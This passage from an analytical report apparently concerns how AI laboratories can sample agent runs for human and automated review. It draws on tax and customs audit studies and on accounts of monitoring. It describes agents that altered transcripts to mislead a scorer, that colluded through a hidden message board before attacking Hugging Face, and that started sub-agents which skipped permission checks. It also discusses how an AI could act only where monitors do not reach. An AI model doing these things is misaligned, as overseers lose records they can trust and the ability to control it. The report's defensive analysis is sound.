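More elaborate ways of choosing the exploratory items barely helped. In country T the best one raised the figure from 56.7% to 57.7%. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple method. Random exploration also lets a laboratory use the same reviews to make an estimate.

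Exploration does not always help. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a different fraud model, added a fourth country and varied the random share from 0% to 100%. The table shows precision over the last six months. Precision here is the share of inspections that found fraud, divided by the highest share possible.

| Country | Best random share | Fully targeted | Best fixed share | Adaptive share | All random |
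|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 20% | 0.264 | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.102 |
| T | 10% | 0.096 | 0.447 | 0.391 | 0.100 |
| M | 0% | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.023 |
| N | 0% | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.100 |

By the end, the fully targeted system in country T was no better than random inspection. In M and N, full targeting was best, which conflicts slightly with the small gains Kim and colleagues found there. Differences of a point or two probably depend on the model and the inspection rate. In C, full targeting led until 2018 and then fell behind, so an office that had tested both approaches in 2017 would have chosen the wrong one for the following years.

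The adaptive system searches for the right random share using a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and shifts towards those that have given good results. Here the options are 21 possible values for the random share, between 0% and 100%. The system also measures how far this week's imports differ from those of the previous four weeks, and limits the algorithm to shares near that value. It did better than full targeting in the two countries where trade changed, and somewhat worse in the two where it didn't. Among new importers in country T, it collected 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1% for full targeting.

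A laboratory would struggle to copy this because it finds too few problem runs. The compromise allocation finds about 7.8 a week, and chance alone would often move the weekly number between 5 and 10, so a bandit would mostly react to noise.

Rarity also limits how much can be learned from exploration. Country T made about 160 exploratory inspections a week and found around nine frauds. Twenty random reviews a week of the invented laboratory's runs would find one problem run every 11 weeks. If the laboratory explored 1% of its runs, as the customs simulation did with imports, it would use up all 200 reviews.

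### The US tax study

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles selective labels by running two kinds of audit. It examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of its main risk models. It selects other returns by risk to collect money, but does not use those results for the estimate or for that model. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one sample could be used both to collect money and to estimate unpaid tax.

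The researchers treated the randomly audited returns from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because they knew each return's audit result (though random audits also miss some evasion, as "When the signal misses what it is meant to catch" explains). Each year, each selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and estimated the average amount of tax that taxpayers had under-reported. Results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could draw only on results from 2006. All methods selected at random in the first two years. After that, most used a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the audit result from 500 items on the return. The researchers repeated the exercise with 20 random seeds, each time offering the methods a different 80% of the returns.

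In the table, bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true value, and the standard deviation shows how much the estimate varied between repetitions. Both are percentages of the true value. An audit counts as "no change" if it led to an adjustment of less than $200.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation | No change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5 | 14.7 | 53.1% |
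| Greedy: highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4 | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Optimistic: bonus for uncertain predictions | $42.4M | 15.3 | 9.4 | 38.6% |
| Greedy with a random part, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1 | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| Same selections, estimate from the random part only | $41.3M | 4.3 | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5M | 0.4 | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower variance | $40.5M | 0.6 | 24.5 | 38.3% |

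Every method that used predictions recovered more than three times as much as random selection, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking among them is uncertain. Their estimates differed much more. Greedy selection's estimates were off by 16.4% on average because its model was trained mainly on high-risk returns and then used to predict the rest. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which the researchers designed, gave nearly unbiased estimates, but they varied widely between repetitions.

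The typical error, counting both bias and random variation, is about 19% for greedy selection and 31% for the first version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, so greedy selection's biased estimate is likely to be closer in a single year. Averaging several years reduces an agency's random variation but not its bias. If errors are independent from year to year and the bias stays the same, Adaptive Bin Sampling becomes more accurate after four years.

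The model-based estimate from the greedy method with a random part had a typical error of just under 10%. On the same assumptions, Adaptive Bin Sampling would need about 25 years of averaging to match that. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. A laboratory has a further reason for caution, because a model-based estimate uses the model's predictions for cases nobody examined. If the model scores a kind of problem run as harmless, the estimate will count those unexamined runs as harmless too.

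### Why greedy selection did well

Purely greedy selection recovered the most tax, even though it included no deliberate exploration after the first two years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that some exploration happened by accident. The model made errors, the mix of returns changed every year, and the returns came from a random sample designed to cover all kinds of taxpayer, so the highest predictions included many ordinary returns. The researchers warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

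The two initial years of random audits probably helped too. Nearly half of random audits led to a change, so 1,200 of them would have produced more than 500 informative cases, whereas 1,200 random reviews at the invented laboratory would find about five problem runs. The laboratory also reviews only 1% of its runs, compared with about 5% of returns in the study, so a greedy model could select runs only from the riskiest strata and never reach ordinary runs by accident.

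The optimistic method explored by adding a bonus to returns on which the decision trees disagreed. It audited more people with high incomes than greedy selection did but did not recover more money. Audit results vary widely at high incomes, so the trees may disagree there even when they have plenty of data. A laboratory that sends reviewers wherever its model is unsure could likewise have them read many runs whose outcomes are simply hard to predict.

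### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Adaptive Bin Sampling combines a learned risk model with the kind of stratified draw described earlier. With a budget of *K* reviews, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on all past results and predict the outcome for every new case.
2. Select a fixed number of cases with the highest predictions, which may be zero.
3. Transform all the predictions with a function that keeps their order. A setting called α controls how strongly it favours high predictions.
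4. Group the transformed scores into bins so that scores within each bin are as similar as possible. Every bin must hold at least as many cases as there are reviews left.
5. Give each bin a probability in proportion to its average transformed score.
6. For each remaining review, draw a bin with those probabilities, then draw one case from it at random, without repeats.
7. When the results arrive, estimate the total with the Horvitz-Thompson formula and return to step 1.

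One of the two transformations that Henderson and colleagues tested is the logistic function

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r − κ)))

where r is the prediction for a case and κ is the K-th highest prediction. When α is close to zero, every case scores about 0.5 and the bins have nearly equal chances. As α rises, scores above κ approach 1 and those below it approach 0.

Suppose the invented laboratory selects no runs automatically and the transformed scores form three bins.

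| Bin | Runs | Average score | Chance per draw | Expected reviews | Design weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 18,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 4 | 4,500 |
| Middle | 1,600 | 0.20 | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| High | 400 | 0.78 | 78% | 156 | 2.6 |

A run in the high bin has an inclusion probability of 156/400, or 39%. The minimum bin size in step 4 keeps these probabilities exact, because a bin can't run out of cases even if every draw lands there. The estimate is therefore unbiased each week, even though the model learned from selective labels, as long as the laboratory fixes and records the probabilities before the draw.

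The large weight in the low bin explains the method's high variance. Henderson and colleagues address this by setting a minimum on each bin's chance of being sampled, which they call trimming. A 15% minimum would give the low bin 30 reviews on average and reduce the weight to 600. In the tax data, trimming made it possible to keep the variance down in settings with high recoveries. The lower-variance version recovered about $1 million less tax but reduced the standard deviation from 31.0 to 24.5.

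### Repeated trials of an AI agent

The evidence closest to AI experiments comes from *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026), a September preprint about testing agents on a limited budget. It uses 824 recorded trials of 70 airline customer-service scenarios from the benchmark τ-bench, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario. In each trial, a GPT-4o agent dealt with a customer simulated by the same model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents.

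The researchers replayed recorded trials instead of running new ones, shuffling each scenario's results and revealing one whenever a selection rule picked that scenario. They did this 30 times and gave every rule the same shuffled order. A failure counted 5 points if the task involved an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it changed a booking in other ways, and 1 if it only looked something up.

The main rule uses *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method. For each scenario, it keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random and multiplies it by the impact score. The scenario with the highest product gets the next trial. Suppose one scenario has failed in three of four trials and another with the same impact is untested. If the rule starts with no knowledge of either, it picks the untested one a third of the time. A scenario with ten trials and no failures would be picked over an untested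 one of equal impact only one time in twelve. The rule therefore explores less as evidence accumulates. A second version adds a model that predicts failures from features known in advance, such as whether a task involves a payment.

The table shows the points each rule found as a percentage of what an oracle could have found by picking the worst recorded results.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
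|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the best rule, which used Thompson sampling, found 86.1% of what the oracle could, compared with 24.9% for spreading trials evenly. A simpler rule, which multiplied the impact score by the observed failure rate and chose at random a tenth of the time, reached 82.1%. At 100 trials the simpler rule was slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. Thompson sampling was clearly better only at 300 and 500 trials, so a laboratory should probably start with the simpler rule.

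The size of the improvement depends on two features of the test that a laboratory's runs would not have. First, failures were common. The paper's cost figures imply that even the uniform rule found about 22 in 50 trials, whereas a random draw of 50 runs in the invented week would find 0.2 on average. Second, the rules could repeat a failing scenario and earn the same points again. The best rule found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, with an average impact close to 5, so it was mostly repeating irreversible tasks that the agent nearly always got wrong. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

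A laboratory can apply the method directly to evaluations it repeats. Most research runs happen only once, though, and rereading a log is not a new trial, so for these runs the laboratory has to learn about groups, such as templates, types of campaign or strata. Thompson sampling could then stop exploring a group too soon, much as Neyman allocation does in a stratum where reviewers have found nothing. If 100 reviews of stratum A had found nothing, Thompson sampling's random draw for A would exceed stratum C's 4% rate only about once in 60 attempts. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario that received few trials as verified safe.

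### Mostly targeted or substantially random selection

The case for mostly targeted selection is that reviews are scarce and known dangers need attention now. Greedy selection recovered the most tax in Henderson and colleagues' study, and full targeting was best in two of the four countries Mai and colleagues studied. Critics of random tax audits also object that the audits burden honest people. That objection is weaker for experiments, where a review that finds no problem takes staff time and may delay a project, but nobody is accused of anything. Exploration does mean missing some problems that targeted reviews would catch. In the invented week, reviewers would find about three more problem runs if the 75 minimum reviews moved from stratum A to stratum C.

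Those who want a substantial share of reviews chosen at random can point to country T, where full targeting failed badly, and to the proof that an insurer can keep investigating the claims it thinks most likely to be fraudulent and never learn the truth. They are also right that targeted reviews alone can't show whether the targeting has got worse. If the number of problems found falls from eight a week to two, the agents may be behaving better or the model may be selecting the wrong experiments, and the targeted reviews would look the same in both cases.

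The disagreement is partly about how quickly the cases change. Mai and colleagues found that full targeting tended to do worse the more imports differed from those of the recent past, with a correlation of −0.55 in country T and −0.23 in country C. AI laboratories often replace their agent models and constantly try new methods, so their runs probably resemble country T's imports more than country M's. No published study appears to have measured this.

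Problem runs are rare, which complicates the argument for randomness. Random inspections in country T found enough frauds to retrain the model, but a laboratory's random reviews would find very few problem runs. Those reviews are more useful for estimating prevalence and noticing change than for training, so most of the training examples will have to come from targeted reviews. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved results, although the IRS leaves such audits out of its own.

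A laboratory can therefore keep the 75 random reviews in stratum A and smaller minimums in the other strata, and use a learned model to allocate the rest. It should keep the minimums fixed for months at a time, even if reviewers find few problem runs that way.

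## When the signal misses what it is meant to catch

A laboratory can have sensible strata, find a steady number of problems each week, and still miss an entire kind of problem. If its triage signals rank runs with that problem as harmless, few of them reach a reviewer, and the weekly figures look much as they would if the problem did not exist.

### Four ways to miss a problem run

Reviewers find a problem run only if it is on the list, the draw selects it and the reviewer recognises what is wrong:

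chance of finding = chance of being listed × chance of selection × chance of recognition

Selection can fail because a run is mislabeled or because the laboratory doesn't measure the trait that makes the run dangerous. The other two terms can each fail in one way, so there are four possible failures in total.

| Failure | Example | Does a random floor help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A run listed as isolated has internet access | Yes | Network logs |
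| Unmeasured trait | Runs contact one another, and no field records it | Yes | New signals |
| Reviewer cannot recognise the problem | A subtle change to a safety test looks like tuning | No | Seeded cases, deeper review |
| Run absent from the frame | An agent works from an account that keeps no logs | No | Independent records |

A random floor only raises the chance that a run is selected for review. This helps when a run has the wrong label, because a reviewer who draws it can compare the label with the logs. The reviewer may also notice a dangerous trait that nobody thought to measure. But a floor can't select a run that is missing from the list, or help a reviewer recognise a problem in a run that looks normal. If 95% of problem runs are on the list and reviewers recognise 70% of those they read, the laboratory will find at most 66.5% of problem runs, even if it reviews every run on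 the list.

### How large the random floor should be

Suppose a new agent model produces 40 problem runs a week in stratum A of the invented laboratory, and every triage signal rates them as harmless. If reviewers read *n* of the stratum's 17,000 runs at random, and recognise any problem they see, their chance of finding at least one of the 40 is about

1 − (1 − n / 17,000)⁴⁰

The table gives this chance for three floor sizes. It also gives the 95% upper bound on the number of problem runs per week in stratum A if reviewers find none.

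| Weekly reviews in A | Chance of a find in 1 week | In 12 weeks | Upper limit after 1 clean week | After 12 clean weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 36 | 8% | 64% | 1,357 | 117 |
| 75 | 16% | 88% | 666 | 56 |
| 118 | 24% | 96% | 426 | 36 |

If all 118 reviews in stratum A find no problems, the prevalence there could still be about 2.5%. That would be 426 problem runs, nearly five times as many as the whole laboratory has in an ordinary week. A clean week is therefore a poor reason to lower the floor.

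To choose a floor, the laboratory can decide how many problem runs a week it wants to notice (*K*), how many weeks it can wait (*t*) and how sure it wants to be (*c*). For a stratum of N runs,

n = N × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/(K × t)))

If a problem affects 40 runs a week, stratum A needs 106 reviews a week for a 95% chance of noticing it within 12 weeks. The same chance of noticing it within four weeks requires 315 reviews a week, which is more than the laboratory's entire capacity. The earlier minimum of 75 reviews a week was based on a problem affecting 170 runs a week. With 75 reviews a week, it would take about 17 weeks to reach a 95% chance of noticing the smaller problem.

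These figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every problem run they open and that the problem continues. If reviewers recognise only half of those runs, the 12-week floor doubles to about 212 reviews a week. An incident confined to seven runs in a single week, the number involved in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, would have only a 5% chance of appearing among 118 reviews. A floor of this size is a reasonable way to discover problem behaviour that agents repeat for months, but it is a poor defence against a single serious event, which the laboratory has to block when it happens.

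### Audits that selected evaders and found nothing

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of reviewers who read the right files and missed the problem. The IRS's random audits cover all kinds of taxpayer, so rich evaders have a known chance of selection. The paper compares the audit results with information from other enforcement work, including a crackdown on hidden offshore accounts.

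Some people who disclosed offshore assets during the crackdown had been randomly audited shortly before it. In more than 90% of those audits, the auditor had not discovered that the taxpayer had foreign assets to report. Random audits also missed most evasion through pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. After correcting for both, Guyton and colleagues estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the income distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. Sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect accounts for 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1%.

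A larger random sample would have made the wrong estimate more precise. The tax agency adjusts for evasion its auditors miss, partly by comparing how much different auditors find in similar returns. That works when some auditors are better than others at spotting a problem. If an offshore account leaves no trace in the documents any of them examine, even the best auditor misses it, so the comparison shows no gap.

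Guyton and colleagues also suggest why the problem is worst among the richest taxpayers. Concealment has a fixed cost, and rich taxpayers have more reason to pay it because they face higher audit rates. An agent that knew its laboratory concentrated review on runs with network access would have a similar reason to hide its conduct there. The analogy applies only to agents that plan around human review, and most problem runs may not involve such an agent. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files is usually not trying to deceive anyone.

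Reviewers can also see the evidence but miss its significance. A letter to Anthropic from US Representative Greg Casar refers to OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had observed its models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. More sampling would not have helped much, since someone had already found the behaviour.

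### Checks that miss the same runs

Adding a second check to an unreliable one helps less if the two have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of problem run that both miss for the same reason.

For a particular problem run, let m₁ be the chance that the first check misses it and m₂ the chance that the second does. If the checks work separately, the chance that both miss that run is m₁ × m₂. But some runs are harder than others, so both numbers vary from run to run. Averaging over all problem runs gives

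P(both miss) = average m₁ × average m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when the runs that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose each check misses 20% of problem runs on average. With no covariance, they miss 4% together. Now suppose that 80% of problem runs are ordinary, and each check misses those 5% of the time, while the other 20% are hard, and each check misses those 80% of the time. The average is still 20%, but the chance that both miss is

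0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%

If the two checks were independent, both would miss 4% of the time, but the covariance adds 9 percentage points, which brings the joint miss rate to 13%. Nearly all the runs that both checks miss are hard ones. A third check of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to about 10%, whereas three independent checks would all miss less than 1% of the time.

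In the next table, the first check stays the same and the second varies. All three versions of the second check miss 20% of problem runs overall.

| Second check | Misses, ordinary runs | Misses, hard runs | Both checks miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same weakness as the first | 5% | 80% | 13% |
| Equally good at everything | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Opposite weakness | 23.75% | 5% | 1.75% |

The covariance in the last row is negative, a possibility Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller worked out for software in 1989. A laboratory choosing a second monitor should therefore look at which runs each candidate misses as well as how many, because a monitor with a worse overall record could still be the better addition.

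Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested software engineers' hope that separate teams would make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and each program was run on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. On 1,255 inputs, however, at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. On a few inputs, eight failed at once. A later analysis with Susan Brilliant found that programs could fail on the same inputs even when their mistakes had no logical connection, because some inputs were simply difficult. Adding a second reviewer who never speaks to the first therefore does not remove the errors they share because a case is difficult.

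Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability rose, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

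A laboratory most needs to know how often two monitors are wrong about the same run, and neither study measured this. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not apply to monitors that decide only "problem" or "no problem", because two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. A laboratory would have to measure how often that happens on its own logs. Still, the results are a good reason not to multiply two monitors' miss rates together to estimate how often both will miss a problem, even if the monitors come from different companies.

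In an example closer to laboratory practice, an Anthropic monitor made a mistake because an agent claimed to be in a simulation. Any other monitor that reads that claim could make the same mistake.

### Anthropic's monitoring rates

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers events up to 15 July, describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. The two main offline monitors are language models. One reads only what the agent produced, and the other also reads the prompt. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the share of each kind of traffic they read. The last column below adds how many separate items an agent would have to produce for the monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one, assuming it samples at random.

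| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Responses with extended reasoning, common agent software | Output | 100% | 1 |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 59 |
| Potentially consequential tool calls, common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 1,497 |
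| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

This is a stratified, risk-weighted design, with higher rates where an agent is more likely to do damage. The bottom row looks like a minimum rate of random sampling, but Anthropic does not apply it consistently, so outsiders can't know an item's inclusion probability or calculate its design weight. Even a consistent rate of 0.02% would give each item a weight of 5,000, so a single find would add 5,000 to the estimated total.

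Some traffic has no chance of being selected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitors cover most internal users and exclude some non-coding uses. By his account, they also skip steps in which the agent uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. He objects that a monitoring system should never have zones completely safe from review, and would give every output a small random chance of being reviewed. This argument for a random floor is strong here because a small floor costs much less with automated reading than with human reading. He would also have the monitors flag anything they can't explain, which could catch traits nobody thought to list but would still miss an exploit that looks routine.

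*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises part of Anthropic's case that the risk is low. Anthropic argues that a model that tried to cause certain reversible kinds of harm inside the company would probably try more than once. A monitor would read many of these attempts, so Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then limit the damage. The arithmetic is the same as for a random floor. If a monitor has a 25% chance of reading each attempt, it has a 95% chance of reading at least one of 11.

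The argument depends on attempts being spread roughly at random across monitored and unmonitored work. If an agent makes attempts only in unmonitored work, none of them will be reviewed, however many it makes. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked Mythos 5, a newer internal model and earlier ones to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned these. That is mildly reassuring, but only if the models answered honestly and the questions drew out what they knew.

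After the first monitor flags cases, a second stage filters out common false alarms before people see them. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the true positives. Suppose the first monitor reads 25% of attempts and flags every bad one it reads, and the filter discards 60% of those flags. If the filter discards them at random, each bad attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a person, and 29 such attempts are enough for a 95% chance that at least one does. If it always discards the same kinds of misconduct, those kinds never reach a person, however often they happen. Published loss rates don't show which is happening, so a laboratory would have to draw a random sample of discarded flags and have people look for a pattern.

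Outside scrutiny of the system has been limited. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers call their assessment relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Such a review can find weak reasoning but not incidents that the company itself missed.

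The rates have also changed since July. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. This wider sampling frame addresses the most serious weakness in the July design, though it still leaves out some agents.

### Agents nobody was recording

One incident in the August document involved agents that were missing from the sampling frame. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also not monitored. People discovered these agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

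Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. A prevalence estimate from a random sample would have been wrong here, and its margin of error would not have accounted for this, because these runs were missing from both the sample and the total it was meant to represent.

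The fault that causes a failure can also prevent the record that would reveal it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking harmful biological content for outside contractors and turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The setting was in effect from May 2025 to April 2026, and no flags from that period reached a reviewer.

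Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Sixty-two did not come from authorised attempts to test the safeguards, and rud.is reports that the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This check was possible only because the raw conversations still existed. The conversations were with contractors, not research runs, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake with experiments if one setting controlled both a safeguard and its log, because an empty log would then be no evidence that the safeguard was working.

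### Isolation and transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face combined several of these failures. OpenAI was running a cyber-security evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

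A sampling design that relied on the intended settings would have treated those agents as unconnected runs, leaving reviewers with the same difficulty they face when they read a campaign one run at a time. Laboratories should therefore measure contact between runs. There were so many agents that a random floor would have had a good chance of selecting some of them, but reviewers would still have needed to follow the messages from one run to the next.

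The transcripts were not a complete record either. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 and found that roughly 7% recorded actions that differed from what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search missed at least one alteration they already knew about. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had been reset. In the cases they saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts aimed to mislead the evaluation's automated scorer, not a human reader, but the alterations would have the same effect on a human reader.

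The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion. Such a set works for reconstructing an attack, but it would miss agents that had used the message board without leaving those signs. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, selected for contact with the board.

AI systems did much of the reading because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in an early analysis and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was assessing. In one case it failed to say plainly that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. A shared blind spot is easiest to imagine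 when a model reviews its own runs. This case is about as close to direct evidence of one as outsiders have, but it is anecdotal because nobody ran a different model on the same transcripts for comparison.

### Signals from separate sources

If a transcript is wrong, two monitors that read it will both be wrong. A laboratory gains more by adding records that agents do not write, such as firewall logs and cloud bills, than by adding a second monitor that reads the same transcript.

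Reviewers can also use separate records to test whether the list of runs is complete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They estimated that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity, because parts were missing.

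A laboratory can do the same every month by drawing 100 network connections, or 100 blocks of processor time, and tracing each back to a run on the sampling list. If all 100 match, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of connections or blocks come from unlisted runs. The test must start from the connections or processor time, because starting from the list and checking that each run has a log would find missing logs but not runs missing from the list.

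This check only works if the second record is independent of the first. An agent that connects through an unlogged account may appear in neither the run list nor the network record. The laboratory therefore needs at least one record that neither agents nor researchers can turn off. A cloud provider's invoice is a crude example, but it would still include the charge for an unlisted job.

### Planting known problems

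A *seeded case* is a problem run that the laboratory plants, with a known answer. It can test selection and recognition separately, which is useful because failures in each need different remedies.

To test selection, the laboratory creates a realistic record of a problem run, has the triage system score it and notes its inclusion probability. The laboratory doesn't have to wait to see whether this seeded case is drawn for review. Under the compromise allocation, a seeded case has a 16% chance of review in stratum D and less than 0.5% in stratum A. If cases modelled on credential theft keep landing in A, a triage signal is failing to catch them.

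The hypothetical laboratory tests recognition by putting seeded cases directly in reviewers' queues. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their estimated recognition rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. Five seeded cases a week would take up 2.5% of the laboratory's reviews and provide 60 results in 12 weeks. If reviewers caught all 60, they would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar cases.

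The main limitation of seeded cases is that people can only plant problems they can think of. In the earlier example, where 80% of problem runs are ordinary and 20% are hard, seeding only ordinary problems would give a recognition rate of 95%, although the true rate is 80%. Asking a language model to invent the cases may not help if the monitors use a similar model. Past incidents are a better source, particularly those discovered by accident, because the existing checks have already missed them.

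Anthropic ran a similar test without planting anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's widened search of its transcripts found all four incidents it already knew about. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Anthropic designed the search after studying those incidents. The result shows that the search could find more incidents of the same kind if the records contained any, but not that it could find other kinds.

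Planting too many cases would also distort the result. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did. Reading an experiment's log is a different task, but reviewers who find something in every fifth run will probably be more alert than those who find something once a month. The laboratory should keep planted cases rare, avoid telling reviewers which weeks contain them, and remove them before estimating prevalence.

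### Reading a few runs much more closely

Seeded cases can't reveal a kind of problem that nobody has imagined. To look for such problems, a laboratory can re-examine a random sample of the runs that reviewers have cleared, in much greater depth. It might rerun the experiment, compare the transcript with network and storage records, and check whether the results support the conclusion.

The second examination should use evidence that the first reviewer lacked. A second reviewer who spends twice as long on the same transcript may repeat the first reviewer's mistake with more confidence. The random tax audits in Guyton and colleagues' study were thorough by ordinary standards but missed hidden accounts, which came to light through information from outside the tax return.

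Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in model credits examining a single incident, and still had to leave most of the reading to AI. A laboratory can afford only a few such reviews, so it matters which incidents it chooses.

Suppose ordinary reviewers miss 20% of the problem runs they read. Under the compromise allocation, they would open about 7.8 problem runs a week and wrongly clear about 1.6 of them. If the laboratory picked ten cleared runs a week at random for a closer review that caught every mistake, it would find one mistake about every 12 weeks. Picking all ten from stratum D would find one about every three weeks. A sensible plan would take most of the ten from C and D, and a few from A and B in case reviewers make different mistakes there. Each cleared run needs a known chance of closer review so that the laboratory can weight the mistakes it finds and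 correct its estimate of prevalence.

### Estimating what two checks both missed

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many cases exist from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. If the first search finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

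N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The reasoning is that if the second search found half of what the first one found, it probably found half of everything.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 problem runs, and two independent checks each find 80. The checks would have about 64 runs in common, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the correct total of 100. Together they would have found 96, leaving four of the estimated 100 still to find.

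The estimate is too low when both checks tend to find the same cases. With the shared weakness in the earlier example, each check still finds 80, but 73 of these are the same. Together they find 87, and the formula gives a total of 87.7, which implies that less than one problem run remains undiscovered when 13 do. A large overlap may mean that both checks are good or that both miss the same runs, and the formula always treats it as the first. If the second check had the opposite weakness, the two would have about 62 cases in common and the estimate would be slightly too high, at 104.

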